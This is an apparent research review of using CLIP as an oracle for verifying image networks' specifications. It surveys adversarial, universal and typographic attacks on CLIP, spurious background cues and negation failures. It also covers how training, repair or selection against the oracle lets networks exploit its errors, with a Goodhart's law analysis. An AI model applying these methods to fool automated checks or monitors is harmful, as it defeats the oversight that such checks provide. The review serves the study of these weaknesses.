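| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | AutoAttack (two attacks), 2/255 | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | AutoAttack (two attacks), 2/255 | 77.2% | 0.0% |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | ViT-g/14 | ImageNet | AutoAttack (two attacks), 2/255 | 77.8% | 0.0% |

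A larger encoder gave no protection here. The L/14 encoder started seven points ahead of the smaller B/32 and ended level with it. Larger successors of CLIP may well do better on ordinary pictures, as Mangal and colleagues expect.

CLIP is slightly harder to fool when the categories are broad. On STL10, which has only ten classes of everyday animals and vehicles, CLIP was still right on 11 per cent of the pictures after the weaker attack by Xing and colleagues. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) shows a similar pattern for AutoAttack, with accuracy of 16 per cent on STL10 and zero on ten of 15 datasets. Captions for very different things, such as "wheels" and "ears", probably start out further apart. The advantage nearly disappears at 4/255, where the average accuracy over the 16 datasets was 0.09 per cent, so no single dataset can have stayed above about 1.5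 per cent.

These tests may be too easy for the attacker, who can promote whichever wrong caption is nearest, while "wheels > ears" offers only one comparison to reverse. The closest dataset to that case is PCAM, whose tissue images have only two classes, tumour and no tumour. The attack reduced accuracy on PCAM from 52 per cent to 0.08 per cent. But 52 per cent is barely better than chance, so the two captions' scores were presumably very close to begin with, and the result is weak evidence about comparisons that CLIP normally gets right.

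Xing and colleagues found that small random noise moved CLIP's vector for an attacked picture less than it moved the vector for an untouched one. They call this "false stability". CLIP's scores can therefore be unusually stable when they are wrong. A developer who tried to detect attacked pictures by adding a little noise and checking whether the scores jump would tend to flag untouched pictures instead.

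### SigLIP, and language models that see through CLIP

The evidence is less direct for SigLIP, a newer encoder of the same family trained with a different loss function. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (October 2026) tests whether an attack that raises a picture's similarity to a target also recovers the target. It compares ordinary CLIP, SigLIP and four encoders that their developers had hardened against attack. On its measure, which isn't accuracy, SigLIP stayed near ordinary CLIP and well away from the hardened four at every ε. SigLIP differs from the other encoders in scale and training recipe as well as in its loss, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that SigLIP is hardened just because it is newer.

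Replacing CLIP with a model that answers questions in words does not help much if that model uses CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, passes the encoder's output to a language model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), its average accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 54.6 per cent to 14.0 per cent under attack at ε = 4/255, and to 12.5 per cent at 8/255. Some of the remaining correct answers may be guessable from the question alone.

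### Images that match every caption

An attacker has far more freedom when the picture doesn't need to look like anything. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for single images that score highly for many captions at once. For captions c₁ to cₙ, they solved

maximise the smallest of s(x, c₁), …, s(x, cₙ)

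Raising the smallest score prevents the search from matching one caption well and neglecting the rest.

The first targets were the titles of ten famous paintings. CLIP gave each real painting a score of about 0.3 for its own title. An image optimised from random values scored 0.54 or 0.55 for all ten titles, although nobody would recognise anything in it. Another image, optimised in the same way for 25 ImageNet classes, outscored 99.92 per cent of the real validation pictures of those classes. It also outscored, on average, about 87 per cent of the real pictures in the 975 classes it was not aimed at. A slower search that used only CLIP's scores, not its weights, still produced an image that outscored 97.92 per cent of the pictures in the 25 classes.

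CLIP's training leaves image vectors and text vectors in somewhat separate regions, a separation known as the *modality gap*. Even a well-matched photograph and caption reach a cosine of only about 0.3, which leaves much room for artificial images to score higher. Freiberger and colleagues argue that photographs cannot get much closer to the captions than this, while an artificial image can because it can leave the region where photographs lie. In support, they found that moving the two regions towards each other made the existing artificial images nearly useless, although new ones made for the adjusted model still worked to some extent.

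An oracle that outputs "yes" whenever a similarity passes a fixed threshold would accept such an image for almost any concept. The comparisons in Mangal and colleagues' language are less exposed, because when an image scores 0.54 for everything, small differences decide whether "wheels > ears" holds. An attacker targeting that comparison would maximise the margin between the two scores instead. The autoencoder that Xie and colleagues use to exclude unrealistic inputs would probably reject the noise-like images. It might accept images from another version of the attack, which changes each pixel value of an existing picture by at most 15/255. These images remain recognisable and score 0.45 to 0.49 for the ten titles. This version worked poorly below about 10/255, so matching many captions at once takes a larger change than reversing one comparison. The same search also worked against SigLIP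 and BLIP, another model trained on images and text.

### Changing the caption

Small changes to the text can also alter CLIP's score. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to sort news articles by topic and let an attacker change one character in each article. The accuracy of the ViT-L/14 model fell from 74.4 to 44.7 per cent. They also used captions to search a collection of photographs. The right photograph came first in 49 per cent of searches, but this fell to 31 per cent when they changed two characters in each caption to move its vector towards that of an unrelated text.

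They also started from a caption's vector and searched for text that the encoder would map to a similar one. With ViT-g/14, the texts they found reached an average cosine of 0.94 with the original vector, yet contained only 44 per cent of the original words. Quite different texts can therefore have nearly the same vector direction.

Changes to captions matter less in a specification than changes to images. The developers write the captions and keep them fixed while the solver runs, so an attacker normally can't alter them. Averaging over several dozen templates should also reduce the effect of an error in any one of them, but not the effect of a badly chosen or misspelt concept name, which appears in every template. Developers can also vary the wording, and a team that tries one name after another until the property passes is searching for a favourable error, even if unintentionally.

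### One change for many encoders

The attacks so far assume that the attacker knows the encoder's weights. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, dropped that assumption and looked for a single change, δ, that works on every picture. They optimised δ, with ε = 12/255, against a pool of public CLIP encoders to move a picture's vector as far as possible from its original position. At each step, their method concentrates on the encoders that the current δ has fooled least.

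They then applied the resulting change to nine encoders outside the pool, including SigLIP. With 64 encoders in the pool, the change removed an average of 63.4 per cent of the nine encoders' accuracy on ImageNet and 89.4 per cent on German traffic signs. An encoder that had been right on 70 of 100 ImageNet pictures would then be right on about 26. With only one encoder in the pool, the loss on ImageNet was 31.2 per cent, so having many public models to use helps an attacker considerably.

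Many of these patterns look to people like buildings mixed with scraps of lettering, but CLIP encoders matched them with unrelated concepts, such as ones involving cheese. The main version of the attack does not let the attacker choose the concept, and it needs a much larger ε than an attack on a known encoder. Still, keeping the oracle's weights secret, or using a second CLIP-like encoder to check the first, gives less protection than one might expect.

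### Fooling the oracle and the tested network together

A false alarm from CLIP isn't yet a hidden violation. Suppose an attacker alters the cat picture until "wheels" outscores "ears". The rule predict(truck) → wheels > ears applies only when the network answers "truck", so if it still answers "cat", both the written and the intended property hold. The same is true of a stop sign that an attacker has hidden from the oracle, as long as the car brakes anyway. For the truck rule, a hidden violation requires a change δ within the limit for which

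f(x + δ) = truck and m(x + δ) > 0

on a picture with no wheels in it.

The first-order estimate suggests how easily one change to an image can fool both the tested network and CLIP, which the accuracy figures for CLIP alone do not measure. Suppose the two models have unrelated gradients, equally large at every colour value and agreeing in sign at half of them. At those values, the same change helps the attacker with both models. At the rest, the attacker can favour each model half the time, so the effects on each model cancel. Each model's output then changes half as much as it would if the attacker targeted that model alone, and doubling ε makes up the difference. By this estimate, two unrelated models that each fail at 1/255 can be made to fail together at about 2/255.

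Independent errors therefore protect much less against a directed search than against chance. In the example of the thousand stop signs, the errors coincided on about one sign because nobody was searching for signs on which they would coincide.

Real networks are also less independent than this. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used CLIP alone to compute a change to pictures, then applied it to ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They averaged CLIP's text vectors over caption templates, much as Mangal and colleagues do to define a concept. They optimised the change to shift a picture's vector in the direction from the caption for what is there to the caption for a target, in this case "hen". With ε = 32/255, the classifiers labelled 69.7 per cent of the altered pictures "hen", averaged over seven families of network. The rate ranged from 41 per cent for Swin,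 a recent design, to 85 per cent for MobileNet.

CLIP and most of these classifiers differed in both training data and architecture, as Xie and colleagues recommend for an oracle, yet a change aimed at one still misled the other. The 69.7 per cent is the classifiers' error rate, not the rate at which both CLIP and the classifiers failed. If the change also fooled CLIP on, say, 90 per cent of the pictures, at least 59.7 per cent would fool both.

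An ε of 32/255 is large, and people can usually see the change, although the study's ten volunteers judged only about a third of such pictures abnormal. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are very small, the method still reached 71 per cent with an ε of 16/255. Other methods for transferring attacks did much worse when Xu and colleagues based them on CLIP, reaching 28 per cent at best on ImageNet. CLIP and a classifier therefore share errors more readily than one might hope, but finding those errors takes some skill.

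An alignment map makes the attack even simpler, because the attacker only has to fool the tested network's own encoder. If the attacker alters a picture until its internal vector matches that of a typical truck, the network's head outputs "truck" and the oracle, using the same vector, outputs "wheels > ears".

### Does it matter if nobody attacks?

These attacks require someone to change the picture after the camera has recorded it, and an attacker with that much access to a real car could more easily interfere with the brakes. Sensor noise is unlikely to have the same effect by accident, since it has no preferred direction, and CLIP's accuracy barely changed under random noise. Bounded changes to pixels therefore probably matter little to how often a car will drive past a stop sign. Patches are a partial exception. Huang and colleagues also built universal patches, which replace only a small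 area of the picture, and someone could try to print one and stick it to a sign.

A proof, however, also covers inputs that no camera will ever record. Let the region be all pictures within 2/255 of a photograph of a truck. To refute predict(truck) → wheels > ears, the solver has to find

m(x + δ) ≤ 0, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i and f(x + δ) = truck

Searching for a counterexample is the same problem as attacking the concept comparison, except that the sign of the margin is reversed and there is an added condition on the tested network. The search covers the same space even though no attacker is involved. A solver strong enough to handle CLIP's image encoder would therefore routinely find the encoder's adversarial examples and return them as spurious counterexamples. The developer would see many counterexamples that are plainly trucks, but would not see an altered cat that fools both models.

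Existing solvers cannot yet handle an encoder of that size, so for now this problem affects the method's planned uses more than its current ones. But training does not need a solver. If developers train a network to satisfy the written rule, and the oracle's score depends on something that training can alter, such as the shared encoder in Mangal and colleagues' design, the gradient passes through that score as it does in an attack. The updates then move the network towards whatever raises the score, including cases where the oracle is wrong.

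## Which ordinary image cues mislead the oracle without any attack?

CLIP also makes errors on unaltered photographs. Trucks usually appear on roads, polar bears usually appear on snow, and a brand name often appears both in a picture and in its caption. From such training data, CLIP learns to use the road, the snow and the printed name as evidence for the concept. These errors matter more for a deployed system than adversarial ones, because real cameras record such pictures and the tested network may have learned to rely on the same cues.

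### What training on captions rewards

CLIP's training processes a batch of pictures and their captions together. Write s_ij for the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j, and τ for a small positive constant. The loss for picture i is

−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

The fraction is the probability CLIP assigns to the right caption for a picture, out of all the captions in the batch. A second term does the same for the right picture given a caption. Nothing in the formula indicates which part of the picture a caption describes.

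Suppose CLIP has to match a photograph of a truck on a road with "a truck" and not with "a cat". The truck alone gives similarities of 0.22 and 0.20. At a temperature of τ = 0.01, the right caption gets a probability of e²/(e² + 1), about 88 per cent. If the road surface adds 0.03 to the similarity with "a truck", the probability rises to 99 per cent and the loss falls from 0.127 to 0.007. Better detection of wheels would lower the loss by the same amount if it also added 0.03. Some reliance on the road therefore reduces the training loss as long as roads are more common in pictures captioned "truck" than in other pictures.

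Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested whether CLIP can locate an object in a picture. They labelled each small area of the picture by comparing its vector with those of the class names. On a standard test set, the labelled areas overlapped those drawn by people by only 16 per cent on average. A model they modified to group related areas reached 51 per cent. They conclude that models like CLIP easily confuse an object with its background, and so are prone to learning spurious links between a label and the object's surroundings.

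### Looking for the wrong reasons inside CLIP

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for such links systematically. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few components from a large stock:

x = Σ aᵢ vᵢ + b + error

Here x is the vector after the last block of CLIP's image encoder, each vᵢ is a fixed direction, aᵢ is the amount of that direction in this picture, and b is a constant. There are 30,000 components in total, of which at most 64 are active for any picture. Some components correspond to recognisable things, such as watermarks or car logos.

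To find out which components CLIP relies on, they computed

R_j = a_j · ∂y/∂a_j

where y is the picture's similarity to a caption. R_j estimates how much of that similarity would disappear if component j were set to zero. The estimate holds up reasonably well, since removing the components with the highest values lowered the similarity much faster than removing components at random.

For each ImageNet class, Dreyer and colleagues then recorded how much every component usually contributed on about 200 pictures of that class. Next, they took pictures of other things that scored highly for the class name and flagged any component that contributed over three standard deviations more than usual. They inspected the flagged components by hand and identified 232 failures of the ViT-B/16 encoder.

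They also tested whether better captions help. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the share of pairs in which a true picture of the class scores higher than a misleading one. The last two columns give the change in AUROC, with standard errors between 0.01 and 0.04.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Example or description | Adding caption templates | Using a longer class description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
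| Ambiguous word | 76 | "crane", the bird or the machine | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Compound noun | 78 | "Egyptian cat" | 0.00 | +0.06 |
| Text in the image | 21 | lettering that matches the class name | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Spurious correlation | 57 | a feature that accompanies the class | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Two thirds of the failures come from the wording of the class name. ImageNet has many compound names, so the proportion would differ for another list, but single-word concepts are clearly risky. "Ears" can also mean ears of corn. Averaging over templates, as Mangal and colleagues do, would probably not help much, but a fuller description such as "the ears of an animal" might. No rewording helped with spurious correlations.

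Dreyer and colleagues compared the captions with purpose-built linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors. The classifiers handled ambiguity and text in the image much better, but they were more vulnerable to spurious correlations. The test slightly favoured the captions, because it included 50 spurious correlations that earlier work had found in ImageNet, the same data used to train the classifiers. The result is still plausible, because nothing in training discourages a classifier from relying on a regularity that holds throughout its training images.

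Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a CLIP model for skin lesions to separate melanoma from harmless lesions. Reddish backgrounds were among its strongest evidence for "harmless". When they made the pictures redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent, while accuracy on harmless lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent. If this classifier were the oracle for the rule "if the picture shows a melanoma, refer the patient", it would miss some melanomas on reddish skin, and the rule would not require a referral for those patients.

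Larger encoders did better on all the tests but still made errors of every kind. Dreyer and colleagues chose the pictures because ViT-B/16 had failed on them, which may explain part of the larger encoders' advantage.

### How much of the error comes from the background?

The best-known test of how backgrounds affect CLIP is CounterAnimals. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as a dataset of photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature-observation app iNaturalist, divided into animals in their typical habitat and animals against an unusual background, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP does worse on the unusual set, and people have taken this as a measure of how much it relies on backgrounds.

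Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, checked this by removing the backgrounds. A segmentation model outlined the objects in each picture, and they kept the outline that gave the highest probability for the correct label. They painted everything else grey and cropped the picture to the animal. For CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, the gap between the two sets shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 percentage points, but it should have disappeared if backgrounds were the whole explanation. They conclude that backgrounds are a factor but perhaps not the main one, and that the animals in the unusual set may be harder to recognise.

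The objection is sound, but the 6.5-point drop doesn't cleanly measure the background's effect either, because cropping also enlarges the animal, which helps most where the animal was small. Rubinstein and colleagues also tried AlphaCLIP, a variant that takes the outline as an extra input and keeps the background. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, which is hard to interpret because the background could still influence the score.

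In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined which regions of a picture CLIP relied on when it made an error. They grouped similar patches into regions, blocked the encoder's access to one region at a time and measured how far the similarity to the predicted label fell. If the important regions lay mostly outside the object, they counted the error as background-driven. The ViT-B/16 encoder misclassified 32.1 per cent of the typical set and 46.6 per cent of the unusual set, but only 6.2 and 7.3 per cent of these errors were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore affected about 2.0 and 3.4 per cent of all pictures, and this increase explains only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the sets. The encoder far more often confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

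One method attributes up to two fifths of the gap to backgrounds and the other only a tenth. They used different encoders, but they also measured different things. Suppose CLIP usually recognises polar bears partly by the snow. On grass, that cue is missing, and CLIP may choose a wrong label based on the bear's shape. Agarwal and colleagues would count this as an error about the animal, because the grass did not suggest the wrong label. Removing the background from both sets would narrow the gap, because the bears on snow would lose their advantage. The lower figure therefore leaves out errors caused by the absence of a familiar background.

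The error that matters most for the truck rule is a high score for something absent, and neither figure measures it. In examples from Agarwal and colleagues, CLIP labelled one picture "croquet ball" because of a grassy field, and it correctly recognised a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the surrounding water. An accuracy test counts the water ouzel as a success, but a specification that relied on the same score might count the bird as present in a picture of an empty stream.

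Agarwal and colleagues built the COVAR benchmark to vary backgrounds deliberately. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. Average accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points compared with the original photographs, though flaws in the edited pictures may account for some of the drop. The drop was close to zero for some classes and over 50 points for others, so accuracy on one concept cannot be reliably inferred from an average over many. Background-driven errors made up 15.6 per cent of all errors, compared with 6.7 per cent on CounterAnimals.

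Making the object smaller had the strongest effect. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder made background-driven errors on about 7 per cent of the pictures with varied backgrounds, and on about 22 per cent once the objects were small. The much larger ViT-bigG, trained on different data, also made errors on about 22 per cent of the pictures with small objects. Agarwal and colleagues found that the training data and the size of the patches into which the encoder divides a picture also mattered, and that using a larger encoder did not by itself solve the problem. This is a problem for the stop sign rule, since a car should detect a sign while it is still far away and small in the picture.

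Objects that often appear alongside the subject cause similar errors. In the UrbanCars test set, types of car usually appear with certain backgrounds and certain other objects. Rubinstein and colleagues report that accuracy on the worst-performing combination was 87.2 per cent for CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder and 64.8 per cent for its older ResNet50. Both reached 100 per cent when everything but the car was removed, so the background and other objects explain the whole loss on this set, unlike on CounterAnimals. However, the method used the correct label to choose the car's outline, and an oracle in use would not have that label.

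### Words in the picture

CLIP can identify an object by a word written on it rather than by the object's appearance. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) traces the discovery to Goh and colleagues, who stuck handwritten labels on objects and found that CLIP gave each object the name written on its label. CLIP learned to read because web captions often repeat the words visible in a picture, such as those on a shop sign or a product. According to the same paper, specialised parts of the image encoder's later layers carry information about text into the final vector, and the weakness persists across model sizes.

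Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) printed the name of a randomly chosen wrong class at several places on each picture in two standard test sets (*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*). CLIP's performance fell by 34.7 per cent on average. Ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet were much less vulnerable, presumably because their training doesn't connect written words with classes.

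*SCAM* (2025) tested 99 models on photographs of real objects with misleading handwritten words, and accuracy fell by 26 per cent on average. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 dropped from 99.1 to 40.1 per cent. Other encoders with the same architecture, trained on different web collections, still scored between 58 and 75 per cent, so the training data must matter a good deal. SigLIP encoders scored between 84 and 87 per cent, so they may be a better choice for pictures that contain a lot of writing. They don't have the same advantage with misleading backgrounds. For the largest SigLIP 2 encoder that Agarwal and colleagues tested, 42 per cent of errors on small objects were due to the background, compared with 30 per cent for OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

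These tests show how far a word can move the score, but not how often that happens by accident. Several of the usual test sets consist of objects with words on Post-it notes, as *Dyslexify* (2025) describes, and few photographs contain a note that misnames the object beside it. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also covers text that often appears near objects, including street signs, billboards, neon signs and watermarks. The 21 cases from Dreyer and colleagues are better evidence of accidental errors because they came from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Such errors can also become far more common under training, as when an image generator learns to write words that raise its score.

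### "Not", "and" and the order of words

CLIP does much worse with captions that state what is absent from a picture than with captions that name what is present. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, gave CLIP models pictures with four possible descriptions each. Most models did about as well as guessing, which would be right 25 per cent of the time. On one set of photographs, OpenAI's CLIP was right 82 per cent of the time when the correct description stated what was in the picture, but only 3 per cent of the time when it stated what was absent.

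CLIP can do much worse than guessing on negated captions if its text encoder mostly ignores "not". Suppose a picture shows a dog and the options are "this image does not include a cat" and "this image does not include a dog". The encoder would treat these roughly as "cat" and "dog", so CLIP would reliably choose the second, which is wrong. Encoders with up to seven times as many parameters did no better, nor did SigLIP. Two medical models lost 16 and 33 percentage points when a question about chest X-rays involved negation.

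Training data is one likely cause. Negation appears in at most 0.7 per cent of training captions, according to *Not Just What's There* (2026), and *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that the captions containing it often do not match their pictures. A caption such as "no parking" may well accompany a photograph of parked cars. In support of this explanation, Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP further on millions of captions with negation, and accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose by 28 per cent. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that more data is not enough, because the problem also lies in how such models compare pictures with text. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that the usual retrieval scores reward ordinary content matching as well as an understanding of negation, and that some of the retrained models returned pictures unrelated to the query. The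 reported gains may therefore overstate how well those models handle "not".

Word order and attributes also cause errors. *Bi-MCQ* cites earlier work showing that CLIP-style models perform poorly on captions whose meaning depends on how the words combine. For example, "a red traffic light and a green car" contains the same words as "a green traffic light and a red car". An encoder that detects the words but not which colour belongs to which object will score the two captions almost equally, and a car that relied on the score could drive through a red light.

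These failures don't affect the rules that Mangal and colleagues checked, because their specification language keeps "not" and "and" outside the captions. But the paper suggests that developers could later simplify specifications by putting the connectives inside the concepts, as in "wheels and metallic", and the oracle would then be subject to the same failures.

A photograph of a spoon might score 0.30 for "metallic", 0.16 for "wheels" and 0.18 for "ears". The formula "metallic > ears and wheels > ears" is then false, because "wheels" scores below "ears". But if the vector for the caption "wheels and metallic" lies halfway between the vectors for "wheels" and "metallic", the spoon scores about 0.23 for that caption. The high score for "metallic" offsets the low score for "wheels", so the comparison "wheels and metallic > ears" is true even though the spoon has no wheels.

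### Six ways to pass the truck rule without wheels

Each of these cues can hide a violation of predict(truck) → wheels > ears if the tested network also gets the same picture wrong. The following pictures are invented, but each uses an error described above.

| Cue | Picture that the network calls a truck | Why the comparison may come out true |
|---|---|---|
| Background | a shipping container standing beside a motorway | asphalt and lane markings usually accompany wheels |
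| Companion object | a fuel pump in front of a blank wall | fuel pumps usually stand next to vehicles |
| Visible word | a shop front with a sign that reads "Wheels" | the written word raises the score for the concept |
| Ambiguous word | a market stall with large wheels of cheese | the picture does show wheels, in another sense |
| Compound noun | a folded truck tarpaulin, with the concept renamed "truck wheels" | the picture matches half of the name |
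| Negation | a cat, with the comparison rewritten as "no ears" > "no wheels" | without "no", the comparison is "ears" > "wheels" |

The rewritten rule in the last row means nearly the opposite of what was intended. Real trucks would fail it, and a developer who saw all those spurious counterexamples would probably notice the mistake, but there is no such warning in the other rows.

The oracle can miss a stop sign when familiar cues are absent, and violations of the stop sign rule then go undetected. A temporary sign at roadworks in a field lacks the usual junction, and an image of a distant sign is mostly background. The tested network may well fail on the same signs.

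This overlap makes backgrounds and companion objects more dangerous than their share of Dreyer and colleagues' list suggests. A classifier trained on photographs of trucks on roads can learn to treat the road as evidence for "truck", and CLIP can learn to treat it as evidence for "wheels", so one picture of a container by a motorway can mislead both. Written words are less likely to mislead both, because ordinary ImageNet classifiers were much less vulnerable to them. The ambiguity of "wheels" cannot mislead a classifier that never receives the word, so it can hide a violation only if the tested network makes an unrelated mistake. Developers can also often remove an ambiguity by rewording the concept's name, but rewording had no effect on the spurious correlations that the two models are most likely to share.

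## What turns the oracle's errors into errors that a network exploits?

An oracle's error becomes an *exploited error* when training or selection favours networks whose violations coincide with it. Models can share errors without this pressure. A shipping container beside a motorway can mislead both CLIP and the tested network because they learned from similar pictures, even though nothing in the tested network's training rewarded it for agreeing with CLIP. If the developers finish training, run the check once and accept the result, the oracle's errors may hide some violations but can't cause more.

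Developers create this pressure when they train the network on a loss derived from the property, repair counterexamples and run the check again, or choose among many networks by their scores. Most teams that take an oracle seriously will do at least one of these, since a failed check is of little use if nobody acts on it.

A similar distinction exists in reinforcement learning, where a *policy* (the trained system that chooses actions) learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) lists four uses for a formula about the order of events in a task: evaluating the policy after training, rewarding it at the end of each attempt, rewarding its progress continuously, and monitoring it as it runs. Both kinds of reward push the policy towards satisfying the formula at every update, while an evaluation after training has no such effect unless somebody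 acts on the result. A monitor doesn't change the reward, but it can still affect behaviour if the policy receives its output.

### Training on the rule

Gradient training needs a loss that changes smoothly, so developers replace "true" and "false" with probabilities. For the rule predict(truck) → wheels > ears, let p be the network's probability for "truck" and q the oracle's probability that wheels outscore ears. A simple loss is

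L = p · (1 − q)

which is large only when the network answers "truck" and the oracle does not find wheels. A small change in the network's weights changes the loss by about

ΔL ≈ (1 − q) · Δp − p · Δq

Training can therefore reduce the loss by lowering p or by raising q.

If the oracle is fixed and works from the pixels, training the tested network can change p but not q. For the container by the motorway, q might be 0.9, and the loss then falls at a rate of only 0.1 as p falls, compared with 0.9 for a picture with q = 0.1. Training on the rule therefore mostly corrects the network's wrong answers where the oracle is right and barely changes the others. This concentrates the remaining mistakes among the oracle's false alarms, but the loss doesn't push the network towards them.

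The design with an alignment map is riskier because the oracle's score depends on the tested network's own encoder. Suppose that, for a picture of an empty road, the network's score for "truck" is p = 0.9 and the oracle's score for "wheels" is q = 0.2. The loss falls at a rate of 0.8 as p falls and at a rate of 0.9 as q rises. Which one moves more depends on how the weights affect each, but the loss favors raising q at least as strongly as lowering p. If training raises q, it creates a new false alarm. Mangal and colleagues did not train their network this way, and a developer who trained only the head would leave the encoder, and hence q, unchanged.

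Training can also lead a network to satisfy a rule vacuously. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy "if P then Q" by always outputting "not P", without learning Q. The danger is greatest when logical constraints provide most of the supervision. With enough labelled trucks in the training data, a network that never answered "truck" would incur a high loss, but training mainly on the rule would add almost no penalty.

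### Repairing and checking again

In the example of the thousand stop signs, the check exposed 38.8 failures and left 1.2 hidden when errors were independent. That calculation assumed that repairing one failure changes nothing else, which is optimistic for a neural network.

Suppose instead that each repair has a 20 per cent chance of causing a failure at another sign, chosen at random. The next check exposes most of the new failures, and the developers repair those too. But 3 per cent of the new failures fall on signs that the oracle misses, and these remain. The developers end up making about

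38.8 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.97) ≈ 48

repairs, which add 48 × 0.2 × 0.03 ≈ 0.3 hidden failures. The total rises from 1.2 to 1.5. Repeated checking does let hidden failures accumulate, but random side effects alone make the problem only slightly worse.

The numbers change if the easiest repair changes the oracle's answer, which can happen when the oracle shares the network's encoder. Retraining might alter the encoder so that a snow-covered sign no longer registers as a sign. The oracle then outputs "no" and the rule stops applying. If a quarter of the first 38.8 repairs worked this way, they would turn 9.7 exposed failures into hidden ones, bringing the total number of hidden failures to 10.9. In both cases, the developers would see a property that used to fail and now holds.

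### Goodhart's law

*Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control purposes. The better-known version of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens. The examples here apply those four ways to image oracles.

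| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with an image oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score equals the goal plus an error, so a high score partly reflects the error | Developers keep the network with the best concept scores out of many, and part of its lead comes from the oracle's mistakes |
| Extremal | The score follows the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones | An optimised image reaches a cosine of 0.54 with a painting's title, while the real painting reaches about 0.3 |
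| Causal | A feature accompanies the goal, and producing the feature raises the score but not the goal | An image generator adds roads because roads raise the score for "truck" |
| Adversarial | Somebody deliberately games the score | A manufacturer trains its network against the stop sign detector that the certification body will use |

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains the causal variant, in which changing one of two correlated things may fail to change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models, where longer answers may score better only because informative answers tend to be long.

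The variants overlap, but they call for different precautions. *Embedded Agency* describes the regressional variant as the easiest to handle, because someone who knows how large the errors usually are can discount a high score accordingly. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate. The score may look reliable in every test on ordinary pictures and fail only when the optimisation is strong enough to produce pictures unlike them.

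The certification example also shows a drawback of Xie and colleagues' proposal that a regulator could supply a reference detector. Publishing the detector lets manufacturers check their own networks, but it also lets them train networks that exploit its errors.

### The best of a thousand networks

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a team trains 1,000 networks and keeps the one that scores best with the oracle. Let V be a network's true quality, X the oracle's error about it, and

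U = V + X

the score. Assume that V and X are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the winner scores about

3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6

Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a score. The winner's quality and error are therefore each about 2.3.

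| Networks to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Oracle's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Choosing by the oracle's score still helped a good deal, since the average network has a quality of 0, though a perfect oracle would have found one with a quality of about 3.2. The main harm in this example comes from believing the winner's score, which is twice its true quality.

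The outlook is worse when the candidates are much alike, as they probably are if the team trained them all with one recipe and only varied the random seed. In general, the expected share of error in the score is

σ_X² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

where σ_X and σ_V are the standard deviations of error and quality. If σ_V is only 0.5, the share rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The best of 1,000 networks then scores about 3.6, of which 2.9 is error and only 0.7 is quality. A team that has already used up the easy improvements is therefore selecting mostly for the oracle's mistakes.

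Testing the winning network on new pictures removes only part of this error. Any advantage it had because the first pictures happened to suit it disappears, but an oracle that reliably mistakes asphalt for wheels will make the same mistake on the new pictures.

### When a few errors are enormous

Large errors are very rare in a normal distribution. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so extreme values remain a real possibility. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined what happens when someone keeps only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold t and then raises t. Under some further technical conditions, they proved that

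heavy-tailed error: E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

light-tailed error: E[V | X + V ≥ t] → ∞

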